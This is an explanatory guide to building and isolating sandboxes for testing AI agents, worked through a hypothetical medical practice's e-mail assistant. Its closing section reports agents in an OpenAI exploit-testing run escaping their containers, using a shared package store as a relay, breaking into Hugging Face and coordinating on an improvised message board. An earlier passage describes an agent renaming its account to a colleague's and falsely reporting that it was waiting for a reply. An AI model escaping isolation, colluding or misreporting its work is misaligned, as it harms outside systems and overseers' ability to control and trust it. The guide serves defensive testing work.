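# Sandboxes for AI agents: testing memory, feedback and limited autonomy before agents are trusted with more

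## What a sandbox for AI agents is and what it is used for

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent can affect and records what it does. Developers use sandboxes to contain damage, since an agent that runs commands or handles messages can delete a file or write to the wrong person. They also use them to learn how an agent behaves when it can send mail, change records or spend money, which an organisation needs to know before it lets the agent do those things without supervision.

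In a hypothetical medical practice with three doctors and about 120 incoming emails a day, an AI agent reads the shared inbox, looks up appointments in the calendar and drafts replies. A receptionist checks and sends each draft, which takes her two hours a day. The practice manager would like the agent to send some messages without approval, beginning with appointment confirmations. A wrong confirmation sends a patient on a wasted trip, but a test result sent to the wrong address breaches confidentiality, which can't be undone.

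### The agent loop

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes this as y = LM(c), where the context c is everything the model receives in one call and y is the model's output. The model retains nothing between calls, so if an agent appears to remember something, other software has stored it and put it back into c.

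That other software is the harness. It passes the model its context, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is the model's request for an action outside its own text, such as running a command or sending an e-mail. The model cannot perform these actions itself, and the harness may or may not carry out a request.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the phases of one such harness, which roughly fit the practice's assistant. Suppose a patient writes to move her Thursday appointment.

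1. The harness assembles the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the context. These cover the agent's role, its tools and its rules of behaviour, and they include what the agent has stored from earlier sessions.
2. It adds the current state of the work, which at this point is the patient's message.
3. It calls the model. The output is either a final answer or a tool call; here it is a request to search the calendar for free slots.
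4. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the context.
5. It checks the length of the context, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Past a set threshold the harness compacts the context, for instance by putting a summary in place of the older parts. Then it returns to step 2.

On the second pass, the model requests a draft that offers the patient Friday at ten. On the third, it returns a final answer and the loop stops. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from a defined starting state to a stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript from its outcome. The transcript is the complete record of outputs, tool calls and results. The outcome is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent can report a booking when the airline's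 database holds no reservation, so a tester who reads only the agent's closing message may wrongly record a success.

In testing, "harness" has long meant software that runs a system against set tasks and scores it. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, distinguishes the agent harness from this evaluation harness on the grounds that the agent harness acts during the task. He proposes that an agent harness must run a loop, give the model tools, manage what enters and leaves the context, and include at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Because so much of an agent's behaviour depends on the harness, a test of "an agent" is always a test of a model and a harness together, as Anthropic points out. If the practice later changes either one, its earlier results come from a different system than the one it now runs.

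### Memory, feedback and guardrails

Persistent memory is information that an agent stores in one run or session and can use in a later one. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) says it typically contains user preferences, records of earlier attempts and facts about the field of work, which the agent retrieves when they seem relevant. In the loop above, the agent receives memory as part of its context and usually adds to it through a tool call. Memory is casually confused with a task's horizon (how many steps it requires) and the model's context length (how much text it can attend to at once). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, distinguishes the three and notes that they can vary independently. For example, the practice's assistant does short tasks but may keep a note about a patient for a year.

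In a feedback loop, the results of an agent's actions shape its later actions. Every agent has one inside each run, because tool results go back into the context. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose test fails. The agent can revise the code, inspect another component, restore an earlier state, ask for help or stop. With persistent memory, the loop can also run between tasks. If the receptionist keeps shortening the assistant's drafts and the assistant stores that fact, next week's drafts will be shorter.

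A guardrail is a mechanism around the model that blocks or changes an action the agent proposes, or refers it to a person. It acts between steps 3 and 4, after the model produces a tool call and before the harness carries it out. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what can happen at that point: permission checks, policy rules, validation of the call's arguments, and approval by a person.

A rule in the system prompt, such as "never send a message without approval", is part of the context, and the model may or may not act on it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes guidance that the model reads from enforced permission rules, and states that mandatory checks need controls outside the model's discretion. The practice therefore needs a harness that holds every send request until the receptionist has approved it, whatever the model outputs.

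Autonomy here means the range of actions an agent may take without a person's approval. An autonomy limit is a rule, enforced outside the model, that sets this range. The assistant's current limit allows it to read, search and draft. The manager proposes also allowing it to send one kind of message.

### From confined programs to evidence

In computing, the word "sandbox" first referred to a way to confine code. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) wanted to protect programs that load extensions by other developers, because a bug in an extension to a database or a desktop publishing program could corrupt the host program's data. They rewrote the extension's machine code, inserting two instructions before each one that might write or jump to an address outside the extension's own region of memory. The added instructions overwrote the upper part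 of the address so that it always fell inside the region. This increased the running time of their test programs by about 4% on average.

They called this sandboxing. The inserted code redirects a bad address without detecting that it is bad, and the program carries on, so the programmer never learns which instruction was at fault. The same paper describes a slower technique, segment matching, that traps the offending instruction and identifies it.

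In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (1996), Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues credited Wahbe's group with the term and applied it to whole programs. Web browsers of the time passed downloaded files to separate viewers, large programs whose developers had mostly not planned for hostile input. Goldberg's group built Janus, a tool that intercepted a viewer's requests to the operating system and refused any that its policy did not explicitly allow. Janus follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the powers its legitimate work requires.

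Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged that Janus was inherently limited to programs that do not legitimately need many privileges. A document viewer needs few, but an e-mail assistant is a much harder case because its job is to read patients' messages and write to patients. Useful and disastrous messages go out through the same tool, so a policy that only allows or forbids the tool cannot block the disastrous ones without also blocking the useful ones.

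Confinement alone, then, will not settle whether the assistant should have the tool, because somebody also has to find out how the assistant uses it. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes how the meaning of "sandbox" has broadened as AI developers took up ideas from other fields. They took a concern for reliable results under known configurations from software testing. They took deliberate attacks and close recording of what follows from cyber ranges, which are contained networks for practising attack and defence. The paper defines a sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing under bounded risk, with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture, and also gives a formal model of it.

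Their framework is a proposal, written chiefly with robots and networked machines in mind. It argues that a sandbox's boundary must make the results interpretable as well as provide isolation, which also applies fairly well to office software. If a log shows that the assistant sent no wrong e-mail, a reader learns little without knowing that the send tool was working and that some of the test messages offered a chance to go wrong. A finding's evidence record is the saved configuration, versions, logs and results that someone can use to check it.

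Several related things are also called sandboxes or are confused with them. The first three rows below follow distinctions that Singh and colleagues draw, and the last narrows their general definition to agents.

| Environment | What it consists of | What it yields | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule | Comparable scores | Safety in use, or behaviour outside the protocol |
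| Simulator | An artificial world that responds to actions | Repeatable records of action and response | That the real world would respond the same way |
| Regulatory sandbox | A legal framework for limited trials under supervision | Approvals, reports, official guidance | That the system is technically sound |
| Agent sandbox | A bounded environment with monitors and means to intervene | Logs, final states and interventions under known conditions | Behaviour under conditions it left out |

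One platform can serve more than one of these purposes. A simulated inbox is a simulator, and it can also support a benchmark if it has fixed tasks and scores. But it is a weak sandbox if it keeps no logs and nobody can stop the agent. According to the taxonomy of Singh and colleagues, a typical weakness of agent sandboxes is that they abstract away identity, privacy and legal consequences. Most of what could go wrong in a medical practice involves one of these.

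### What single-task tests miss

The simplest test of a language model grades its response to one prompt. It is stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one question to the next. Scores on such tests can be a poor guide to agent work. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models' scores on static benchmarks of long-text ability with their performance in four areas of agent work, and found consistently weak correlations. The sample is small and the comparison covers only one skill, but an agent with a growing context needs that skill.

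Giving the model tools and a task with many steps makes the test more like the job, but it also lets an error in one step affect later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was waiting for a reply. A grader that checked only for a running server would have recorded an ordinary failure and missed the renamed account, which the agent never changed back.

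The same study examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its first visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, with one instance reading each, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents fail. Even so, the long gap between fault and symptom is a good reason to record whole runs and not just their endings.

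Each of those runs covered a single task, but memory can carry an error into later tasks. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) finds that most benchmarks still give the agent one short task in a small closed world, so they do not test how knowledge accumulates across episodes or whether behaviour stays consistent over long periods.

Suppose a patient at the practice asks on Monday for her letters to go to her daughter's address, and the assistant stores a note. On Thursday another patient with the same surname writes in, the harness retrieves the note, and the assistant addresses its reply to the daughter. A test that starts each task with an empty memory would miss this error, because the assistant would handle both requests correctly. Feedback can cause errors more gradually. If the receptionist approves short drafts more quickly and the assistant stores quick approval as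 a sign of success, its drafts may get shorter over several weeks until they leave out the instruction to fast before a blood test, even if no single draft looks like a failure.

An agent that works for longer also has more opportunities to take an unwanted action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access while it built new evaluations.

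To catch such failures, the practice needs a test environment that keeps its state from one task to the next, and the order in which it builds one matters. It first decides what the test must show and makes a copy of the office, with an inbox, a calendar and fictitious patients. It then isolates the copy so that messages sent there reach nobody outside it. Next it gives the assistant persistent memory, and after that feedback, because lessons from one run reach later runs largely through what the assistant has stored. Once the practice has seen how the assistant changes over time, it can set limits on what the assistant may do alone and test the guardrails that enforce them. Finally, it decides whether the assistant may send messages without approval, which depends partly on how well behaviour in the copy predicts behaviour in the real office.

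## Deciding what the test must show and building the environment

The practice manager wants to know whether the assistant can send appointment confirmations without approval. This is a narrower question than whether it handles e-mail well, and it calls for a different environment. To test drafting, the practice needs only realistic letters and someone to grade the replies. To test sending, it needs a mail server that delivers to whatever address the assistant chose, patients with similar names, and a calendar that can change between steps. The practice should therefore write down the claim it wants to test before it builds anything.

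### The form of a sandbox claim

Singh and colleagues propose a standard form. In sandbox S, given assumptions A<sub>s</sub>, with interventions I available and measurement procedure M, the system U has property P across scenarios C, with uncertainty Q. Such a result supports a deployment claim D but does not prove it. For the practice, with invented results, the claim might read:

> The assistant sent 300 confirmations in a copy of the office, where a person could stop any run. According to the mail server's records, all 300 went only to the right patient and gave the date and time listed in the calendar. The error rate for messages like these is below 1%, at 95% confidence. We assume that the test messages resemble real ones and that the copied software behaves like the office's. The result supports letting the assistant send confirmations in the real office.

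The 1% comes from a statistical rule of thumb: if n independent runs produce no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If the assistant sent 40 confirmations a day, a 1% error rate would mean two wrong ones in a five-day week. The practice would need 3,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one wrong confirmation every five weeks. The runs would also have to vary, because 300 runs that repeat the same ten messages mostly show how the assistant handles those ten.

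Singh and colleagues sort the assumptions into six kinds. For the practice these are:

- fidelity: the copied mail server treats addresses as the real one does;
- coverage: the test messages include the awkward cases;
- observability: the logs capture every message sent;
- containment: no test message reaches a real person;
- transfer: there is a reason to expect the same behaviour in the real office;
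- governance: someone other than the builder can audit the record.

They argue that a result is misleading when an assumption behind it is unstated, because readers then assume whatever is most favourable. A manager who hears "300 out of 300" will probably assume that some of those patients shared a surname. If none did, the result has little bearing on the error she fears most.

### The eight parts of a sandbox

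The same authors model the sandbox itself as eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). Specifying each one is a quick way to find what a plan has left out.

| Part | In the practice's sandbox |
|---|---|
| U, system under test | The model, harness and system prompt, at fixed versions |
| E, environment | Mail server, calendar, patient records, simulated patients |
| B, boundary | A closed network with no real accounts and no real patient data |
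| C, controllable variables | Incoming messages, starting data, the clock, faults |
| M, monitoring | Logs from the harness, the mail server and the database |
| I, interventions | A stop control, a hold on sending, a reset |
| A, evidence | Configuration, versions, logs, correct answers, scores |
| R, residual risk | Real patients who write in ways no test message did; a leak through the boundary |

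If the receptionist still has to approve every message in the sandbox, she will correct the assistant's mistakes before the messages go out, and the test will measure how well the two work together. The claim being tested is about the assistant alone, so the harness should let confirmations through without her approval and rely on the sandbox boundary to keep them from reaching real patients.

### What to build

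The core of the environment is a task world that keeps its state. When the assistant books Friday at ten, later searches must show that slot as taken. When it messages a patient, the message must appear in the sent folder and in the patient's inbox.

The assistant acts on this world through tools. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment built at Uber for a customer-support agent. It separates read-only tools, which look up customers, orders and policies, from tools that change something, such as issuing a refund or locking an account. The agent has to gather facts with the first group before it can safely use the second. The practice's tools divide the same way, since calendar search is read-only and sending is not. The tools' names, descriptions and error messages should match those in the real harness, because they are all part of the model's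 context.

A simulated patient can be a script or a language model playing a role. A script runs the same way every time, but it can't answer when the assistant asks which of two appointments the patient means. A model can answer if the tester gives it the patient's name, the appointment she wants to move and the times she could accept. But it may also make mistakes, such as accepting a time that its instructions rule out or forgetting why it wrote. The practice should log the simulated patient's messages separately and decide in advance which of its errors invalidate a run, so that nobody is tempted to discard only the runs that went badly for the assistant.

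Seeded data are what the test world contains at the start of a run. Uber's environment ties each test case to its own starting data. For the practice, the seeded data are fictitious patients chosen to make mistakes possible: two women with the same surname, a couple who share an e-mail address, and a patient whose record has no address.

The sandbox also needs its own clock. A patient who writes "tomorrow" means a different date each day, and a test about an appointment on 12 March stops working on 13 March. If every service reads a clock that the tester sets, the same message has the same right answer in every run. The tester can also move the clock forward to trigger a reminder that is due in three days.

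The environment should include faults from the start, since real services fail. Arora and colleagues deliberately include failure states, missing data and ambiguous tool responses. For an assistant that sends messages, an especially important fault is a mail server that accepts a message and then returns an error. An agent that resends without checking will send the patient two confirmations, perhaps for different times if the calendar has changed in between.

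Both the harness and the services should keep logs. The harness log shows which messages the assistant asked to send, and the mail server's log shows which messages were delivered. Uber's platform records every model call, tool call, state change and score as a separate event, and joins the events of a run into one trace. A tester can then find the step where a run went wrong.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop a run and return the test environment to an earlier state. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service in which a person can take over an agent's session through a remote screen at any moment, for example to enter a password that the agent should not have. In a test, the log has to mark each takeover, because otherwise a run that the receptionist rescued will count as a success for the assistant.

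### Real software, mock services and imitated services

One way for the practice to fill its task world is to run the same mail and calendar software as the real office, with each program in a container (a package with its own files and processes) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). AgentBay takes this approach, giving each session a virtual machine with real Windows, Linux or Android and destroying it when the session ends. In the AgentBay paper, Piao and colleagues label their evaluation as using hypothetical data, so the paper is useful as a design but not as evidence of how well the design works.

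A mock service is a small program that accepts the same calls as the real one and keeps its own database. Uber's support environment consists of such mocks. A tester can also have a language model imitate the service. The model receives a description of the service's commands and the calls so far, and writes a plausible response.

| Environment | Fidelity | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
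| Real software in containers or virtual machines | High, including bugs and odd error messages | Setup, licences, memory, slower starts | Good with fixed versions and starting state |
| Mock services | Limited to the behaviour that the builder wrote in | Programming for each tool, then cheap to run | Very good |
| Services imitated by a language model | Plausible responses, but stored facts may shift | Little programming, but a model call for every tool call | Poor, unless the tester records and reuses responses |

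When a language model imitates the calendar, the appointments exist only in the text the model has seen, so it may offer a slot it has already given away, and there is no database to inspect afterwards. This setup is fine for checking early whether the assistant can use a calendar at all. To test the claim about sending, the practice needs real or mock mail and calendar services, but a language model can still play the patients.

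Mock environments also limit what a test can show. Singh and colleagues apply their claim form to an agent with high scores in WebArena, which hosts working copies of web applications, and ToolSandbox, which uses stateful mock tools. They grade the evidence as strong on logging and repeatability. But the tests don't model authority over real accounts, rarely include hostile instructions hidden in the material the agent reads, and use tools without irreversible effects. They conclude that the scores show only that the agent completes the benchmark with sandboxed tools. Their weakest-link rule limits a claim to the strength of its weakest necessary evidence, so higher task scores would not support a stronger claim.

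If the office's mail software can run on its own machine, a real copy is probably worth setting up, because address completion and "reply to all" can send a message to the wrong person. If the office uses a cloud service that it cannot copy, a mock is more practical, and the claim should state the differences between the mock and the real service as a fidelity assumption.

### Returning to the starting state

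Every run must begin from the same state. If an earlier run booked Friday at ten and the reset didn't remove the booking, the next run starts with that slot taken, and when the agent correctly offers Monday, it looks like an error.

Resetting is easy when all the state is in files, because the tester can restore a saved copy. But running programs also hold state in memory. As Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox*, restoring only the files leaves the running program with contents in memory that are no longer on the disk, while restoring only the memory leaves it working on files that have changed since that memory was saved. Restarting everything and repeating each earlier action avoids both problems, but it took 14.2 seconds per restore on the paper's coding tasks. Copying the files accounted for only 4% of that time.

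DeltaBox saves both kinds of state together and stores only what has changed. In the recorded coding runs its developers studied, an average step changed about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files. To make a checkpoint, a saved state it can return to, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top for new changes. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program. To go back, it switches to the old layer and starts a new program from the frozen copy. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds of work, which DeltaBox does while the agent waits for the model, and a restore takes 1.86 milliseconds. Dong and colleagues ran the same tasks on two systems that save whole virtual machines. E2B took 1,072 milliseconds per checkpoint and 425 per restore, and CubeSandbox took 840 and 644.

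These savings matter most when software explores many alternatives and backtracks after almost every step. In such searches, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox. The practice resets once per run, and 3,000 resets at E2B's speed would take about 21 minutes, so it has little need for anything faster.

Remote services are harder. DeltaBox can restore files and programs inside the sandbox, but it can't undo a change in somebody else's database. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, try to cover both. Their system saves local files and programs in much the same way as DeltaBox, and places a proxy between the agent and the remote service. When the agent asks to change a database, the proxy does the following:

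1. It checks whether it could undo the request, and refuses the request if not.
2. It saves the rows that the request will change.
3. It carries out the change and notes which rows the change affected. The database treats steps 2 and 3 as one transaction, so either all of it happens or none of it does.
4. On a rollback, it undoes the recorded changes in reverse order, and then Planarian restores the local files and programs.

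On 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the completion time. On nine system-administration tasks without a remote service, Planarian added 1%, compared with 20% for full snapshots. Guo and colleagues measured both by replaying recorded tool calls, so every system did the same work. The prototype can undo changes only in databases that use SQL, a standard query language, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. E-mail meets neither condition, and no later action can unsend a message that a patient has read. The practice can avoid the problem by keeping its mail server and calendar inside the sandbox, where they are local files and programs like any others.

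A rollback in Planarian restores the environment but leaves the agent's context as it was, so the agent still knows what it tried. This is deliberate and helps an agent search for a solution. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could return to earlier states scored 15 times as high as one that could not. The same feature would undermine a test of the assistant, because an assistant that remembers a failed attempt is no longer trying the task for the first time. Each run therefore needs a fresh context and a defined state of memory as well as a reset environment. The assistant also shouldn't have a rollback tool in the sandbox if it won't have one in the office.

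Guo and colleagues worried that taking snapshots might itself change the results by altering the game's timing, so they added a version that took snapshots but gave the agent no way to use them. The agent in this version scored higher than the agent without snapshots, but lower than the agent with full use of rollback. Testers who add checkpoints to an environment would benefit from making the same comparison.

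Restoring an agent in the middle of a task can also make it repeat an action. If the checkpoint was saved just before the assistant sent a confirmation, the restored assistant may send it again. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), a paper on how systems save and resume agents' work, describes an earlier system, Crab, that addresses this by giving a restored agent stored responses for the actions it has already completed.

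### Running many tests on one machine

A tester who needs thousands of runs will want to run many sandboxes in parallel. Reserving a full share of the machine for each one is wasteful, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. In one set of runs in *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), strict reservation used only 23% of the processor on average. But if the tester puts more sandboxes on the machine, several may become busy at once and slow each other down.

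Li and colleagues measured how a crowded machine affects scores on AlgoTune, a benchmark that tests how fast agents can make a program run. They scored the same finished programs on a crowded machine and on reserved hardware. The scores on the crowded machine differed from those on reserved hardware by an average of +77%, with a standard deviation of 278% across 32 tasks.

Their system, TideSand, holds back a model response that contains a demanding tool call until the machine has room for it, which looks to the agent like a slow reply from the model. TideSand also moves the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk when memory runs short. As a last resort, it stops a tool call, rolls back its sandbox and retries the call later. It rolled back at most 0.44% of calls, so most of the benefit comes from good scheduling. The average score difference fell to −4%, with a standard deviation of 14%, while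 the machine completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as under strict reservation.

The practice does not score speed, so it is much less exposed to this problem. It could still be misled if a calendar search times out only because twenty other runs are using the machine, since the log would show the same error as a fault the tester injected. Running fewer sandboxes at once is the simplest protection.

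### Scoring a run

A scorer can compare the final state of the world with the correct one. If the task is to send a confirmation, the scorer checks that the mail server delivered exactly one message, to the right address, with the same time as the calendar. This check takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and does not rely on the agent's account of its work.

Final-state scoring goes wrong when the scorer checks too little of the state. A check that the right patient received a confirmation will pass a run in which a second patient received one too. Uber's environment counts the records before and after each run to catch any extra ones the agent created. Even a complete comparison misses actions that don't change the state, such as opening another patient's file, and it doesn't assess the wording of messages. Arora and colleagues report that when they rewarded outcomes alone,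 about 40% of the rewarded runs misrepresented a constraint, and about 3.8% of runs contained fabrications. They don't explain how they counted these, so the figures are only a rough indication of the risk.

Scoring the full action history catches mistakes that don't show in the final state. The scorer can fail any run in which the assistant opened an unrelated patient's file or sent a confirmation before checking the calendar. But it can also penalize good work done in an unexpected way. Uber's scorer deducts points for repeating a successful call with identical parameters and for taking more steps than a reference solution. Under those rules, an assistant that checks the calendar again just before sending the confirmation would lose points, although the second check is sensible if a receptionist may have changed the booking in the meantime. It is safer for the practice to list forbidden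 actions and required checks and let the assistant choose its other steps.

Some qualities need judgement, such as whether a message is clear to an anxious patient. A language model can act as the judge and grade these against a written rubric. Uber uses several judges together to reduce random variation between them, but judges that share a bias will still agree on the wrong grade. A judge that reads the assistant's closing message may also accept its claim that everything went well. The practice should have the receptionist grade a sample without seeing the model's grades, then compare the two sets. It should use the mail server's log instead of a judge for anything that can be checked there.

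To test the practice's safety claim, testers should use the final state to determine whether the right patient got the right message, and the action history to determine whether the assistant broke a rule along the way. The model judge can grade tone, which isn't part of that claim.

### Checking the tasks and the scorers

A run may fail because the task is flawed. If the seeded calendar has no free slot on the only day a patient can come, no assistant can book her in. If the scorer accepts only "10:00" and the assistant writes "ten o'clock", correct work is marked wrong. In future work, Arora and colleagues plan to have experts check that tasks are realistic and solvable before large-scale use. A small office can do this check by hand.

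First, a person completes every task using only the assistant's tools and information, and the scorer must pass the result. The receptionist is well placed to do this. If she has to ask a colleague for a fact, the task is missing information. She should then complete some tasks in a different but equally correct way, for instance by checking the calendar before reading the patient's file, and the scorer must pass these too.

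Next, the tester gives the scorer three pieces of bad work, each of which must fail: a correct message sent to the wrong patient, a correct message sent twice, and a confirmation for an appointment that someone has since cancelled. A run in which the assistant does nothing must also fail, unless doing nothing is correct. It often is for this assistant, because everything except a confirmation should wait for the receptionist.

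Finally, the tester scores the same finished run twice. Li and colleagues did the equivalent on reserved hardware and found an average difference of 1%, with a standard deviation of 5%, which measured the noise in their scores. A final-state scorer for e-mail should give the same score both times, but a model judge usually won't. A difference between two versions of the assistant means little if it is no larger than the difference between the judge's two scores for the same run.

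### Component checklist

| Component | Ready when |
|---|---|
| Claim | It names the system's version, the property, the scenarios, the uncertainty and the assumptions |
| Task world | A change made through one tool shows up in all the others |
| Tools | Names, descriptions and error messages match the real harness |
| Simulated patients | They keep to their facts in a sample of logged conversations |
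| Seeded data | Every serious error in the claim has at least one case in which it could happen |
| Clock | All services show the time that the tester set |
| Faults | Each fault occurs on command and appears in the log as deliberate |
| Logs | The harness and the mail server agree on what the assistant sent, and any takeover by a person is marked |
| Stop | A person can halt a run between a send request and its delivery |
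| Reset | Files, running programs and services match the saved state after a run that changed all of them, and the agent starts with a fresh context |
| Capacity | The same recorded run gives the same result on a busy machine as on an idle one |
| Tasks | A person has solved each one with the assistant's tools |
| Scorers | They pass alternative correct solutions, fail planted errors and give stable scores on repeated work |

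## Isolating the agent and checking that the isolation holds

The copied office has fictitious patients, but its mail server could still deliver a message to a real address. Isolation closes such routes. Anthropic divides the risk of running an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and isolation limits the damage. If the assistant writes to the wrong patient, the message goes to an invented mailbox on a closed network.

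In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real outside systems. All three organisations used sandboxes. The causes differed, and no single check would have caught all of them.

### Where the model runs

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, using its open-source framework, Inspect. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute explains that Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends in the commands that the model requests. For the practice, the model runs on its provider's servers, the harness on one machine in the office, and the copied office on a second. When the model requests a calendar search, the harness passes the command to the second machine and receives the result.

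The second machine never contacts the model, so it needs neither an internet connection nor the key that the practice uses to pay for model calls. If the harness ran inside the sandbox, it would need a route to the model provider, and an agent that could run commands might use that route for something else.

The design leaves two openings. The first is the channel that returns results from the sandbox to the harness. The institute warns that a sandboxed agent might in future use it to attack Inspect's own code, so the harness should never execute anything it receives from the sandbox. The second is any tool that the harness runs on its own machine, such as a web search, because that tool acts outside the sandbox no matter how tightly the practice has restricted the sandbox's network.

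### Tooling, host and network

The institute's guidelines classify isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents an agent from escaping the sandbox into the host machine or damaging that machine. Network isolation controls the agent's access to the internet and other systems.

On the tooling axis, the practice's assistant is already quite confined, because it can search, draft and send but has no command line. On the network axis, the practice can disconnect the copied office from everything except the harness. On the host axis, the practice must choose between containers and virtual machines.

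Containers on one machine share its kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A flaw in the kernel can let a program in one container take over the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel must still break through the software that simulates the computer. manveerc argues in *AI agent sandboxing in 2026* that standard containers on shared machines can't safely hold agents that write and run their own code. The institute's toolkit offers Docker containers as an easy start, Kubernetes for larger environments that start and stop containers on demand, and virtual machines under Proxmox for high-risk tests.

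Containers are enough when the agent can call only fixed tools, the data are invented, and a takeover of the host would expose nothing else. The practice meets these conditions if it runs its test on a spare computer. It should use virtual machines if the agent can run commands or install software, if several organisations' tests share the hardware, or if the test encourages the agent to look for security flaws. It should also use them if the assistant starts opening patients' attachments, because a malicious document could take over the program that reads it. Goldberg's group confined document viewers in 1996 because of this danger.

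### Seven layers and a scale of strength

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (georgebuilds, 2026) divides the same ground more finely, into seven layers of defence with one question about each. The right-hand column applies them to the practice.

| Layer | Question | In the practice's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host? | Containers on a spare computer |
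| 2. Resource limits | Can it exhaust the processor, memory or disk? | A cap on each container |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What can it read, write or delete? | Only the copied office's files |
| 4. Network boundary | What can it contact? | The copied mail server and calendar |
| 5. Credential management | Can it see or leak secrets? | No real passwords; the model key stays with the harness |
| 6. Action governance | Can it perform destructive operations? | No tool that deletes records |
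| 7. Observability and audit | Can someone see what it did? | Another computer collects the logs |

Each layer receives a strength score from 0 to 4, according to how hard the control is to bypass. Suppose the practice wants to prevent the copied office from sending mail to the outside world:

- At 0 there is no control.
- At 1 the control is cooperative. A setting names the test mail server, but a program can ignore the setting and use another.
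- At 2 software enforces the rule. The mail server compares each recipient with a list of invented patients.
- At 3 the kernel enforces it. The operating system refuses outside connections, and the agent cannot reverse this.
- At 4 the protection is structural. The virtual machine has no network device, so there is nothing to attack.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely someone can adjust the control. Together, the two scores form each product's "fingerprint". E2B, the virtual-machine service from the restore-time comparison, gets a strength of 4 for compute isolation and 2 for its network boundary. It gets 1 for credentials because the agent can read any secret stored in its environment. According to georgebuilds, the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected credentials, which gives "a false sense of security".

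No product in the taxonomy covers all seven layers, so georgebuilds recommends stacking several and scores the combination by taking the higher score at each layer. This can overstate the protection, because if one product filters network traffic and the other has a route around the filter, the combination is only as secure as that route. The scores are also one developer's judgements, which georgebuilds marks as pending community review. They rate what a product can enforce, so a tool that can block every connection scores well even in an office where someone has left the connection open. The seven questions are therefore more useful to the practice than the scores.

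Layers 1 to 3 roughly correspond to the institute's host isolation axis, layer 4 to its network axis and layer 6 to its tooling axis. Credentials and observability have no axis of their own, and both mattered in the failures of 2026.

### OpenAI: a shared service inside the boundary

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. According to its technical report, each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package store that fetched files from outside for them. Many runs shared one credential for the store.

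This store undermined the isolation between runs because it did not keep its users' activity separate. It also gave the runs a route to the internet, because agents found previously unknown flaws in it and used it as a relay. Some agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

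The direct barriers performed unevenly. On 9 July two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their sandbox. One of them tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It then got out through the package store, a service it had permission to use.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in the store, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had tasks with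 no legitimate solution. The counts are approximate because the investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

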